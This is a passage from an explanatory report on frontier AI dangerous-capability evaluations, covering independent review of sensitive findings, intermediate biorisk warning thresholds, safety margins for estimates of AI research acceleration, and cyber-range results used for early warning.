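Full publication could help attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then add a statement to the public report. METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this arrangement, because the public learned that the August finding was less secure than it had sounded but could not see most of the reasons.

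### Thresholds with room for error

Better evidence is expensive, so developers can act before a model reaches the level they fear. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how much a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic already added protections for Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The proposal would set levels in advance to replace case-by-case decisions like this one.

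A safety margin has to cover measurement error and any improvement that could occur before the next test. For AI research, METR's highest estimate of acceleration was 2.9, about 1.45 times its central estimate of two. If future estimates could be too low by the same factor, a developer would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.4 to be reasonably sure that the true acceleration was still below two. This is only a rough guide, because METR's range reflects different ways of analyzing benchmarks and is not a statistical confidence interval.

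The choice of measurement matters as much as the size of the margin. On the Zero Energy range, success went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to every finished run with GPT-6 Astra, so a warning level of, say, 20% would have given no warning. Partial progress can give earlier notice. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones before any model finished it, and GPT-5.6 Sol could solve some of Irregular's Hard challenges.

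Acting early has drawbacks. Biological safeguards can block legitimate researchers, and a warning level that nearly every new model crosses may stop influencing decisions. Lowering the threshold also does not eliminate measurement error, because some models will score close to the new threshold. But a mistake there is less serious, because a developer that fails to notice a model has crossed the warning level may still have time to correct the error before the model can do the harm.
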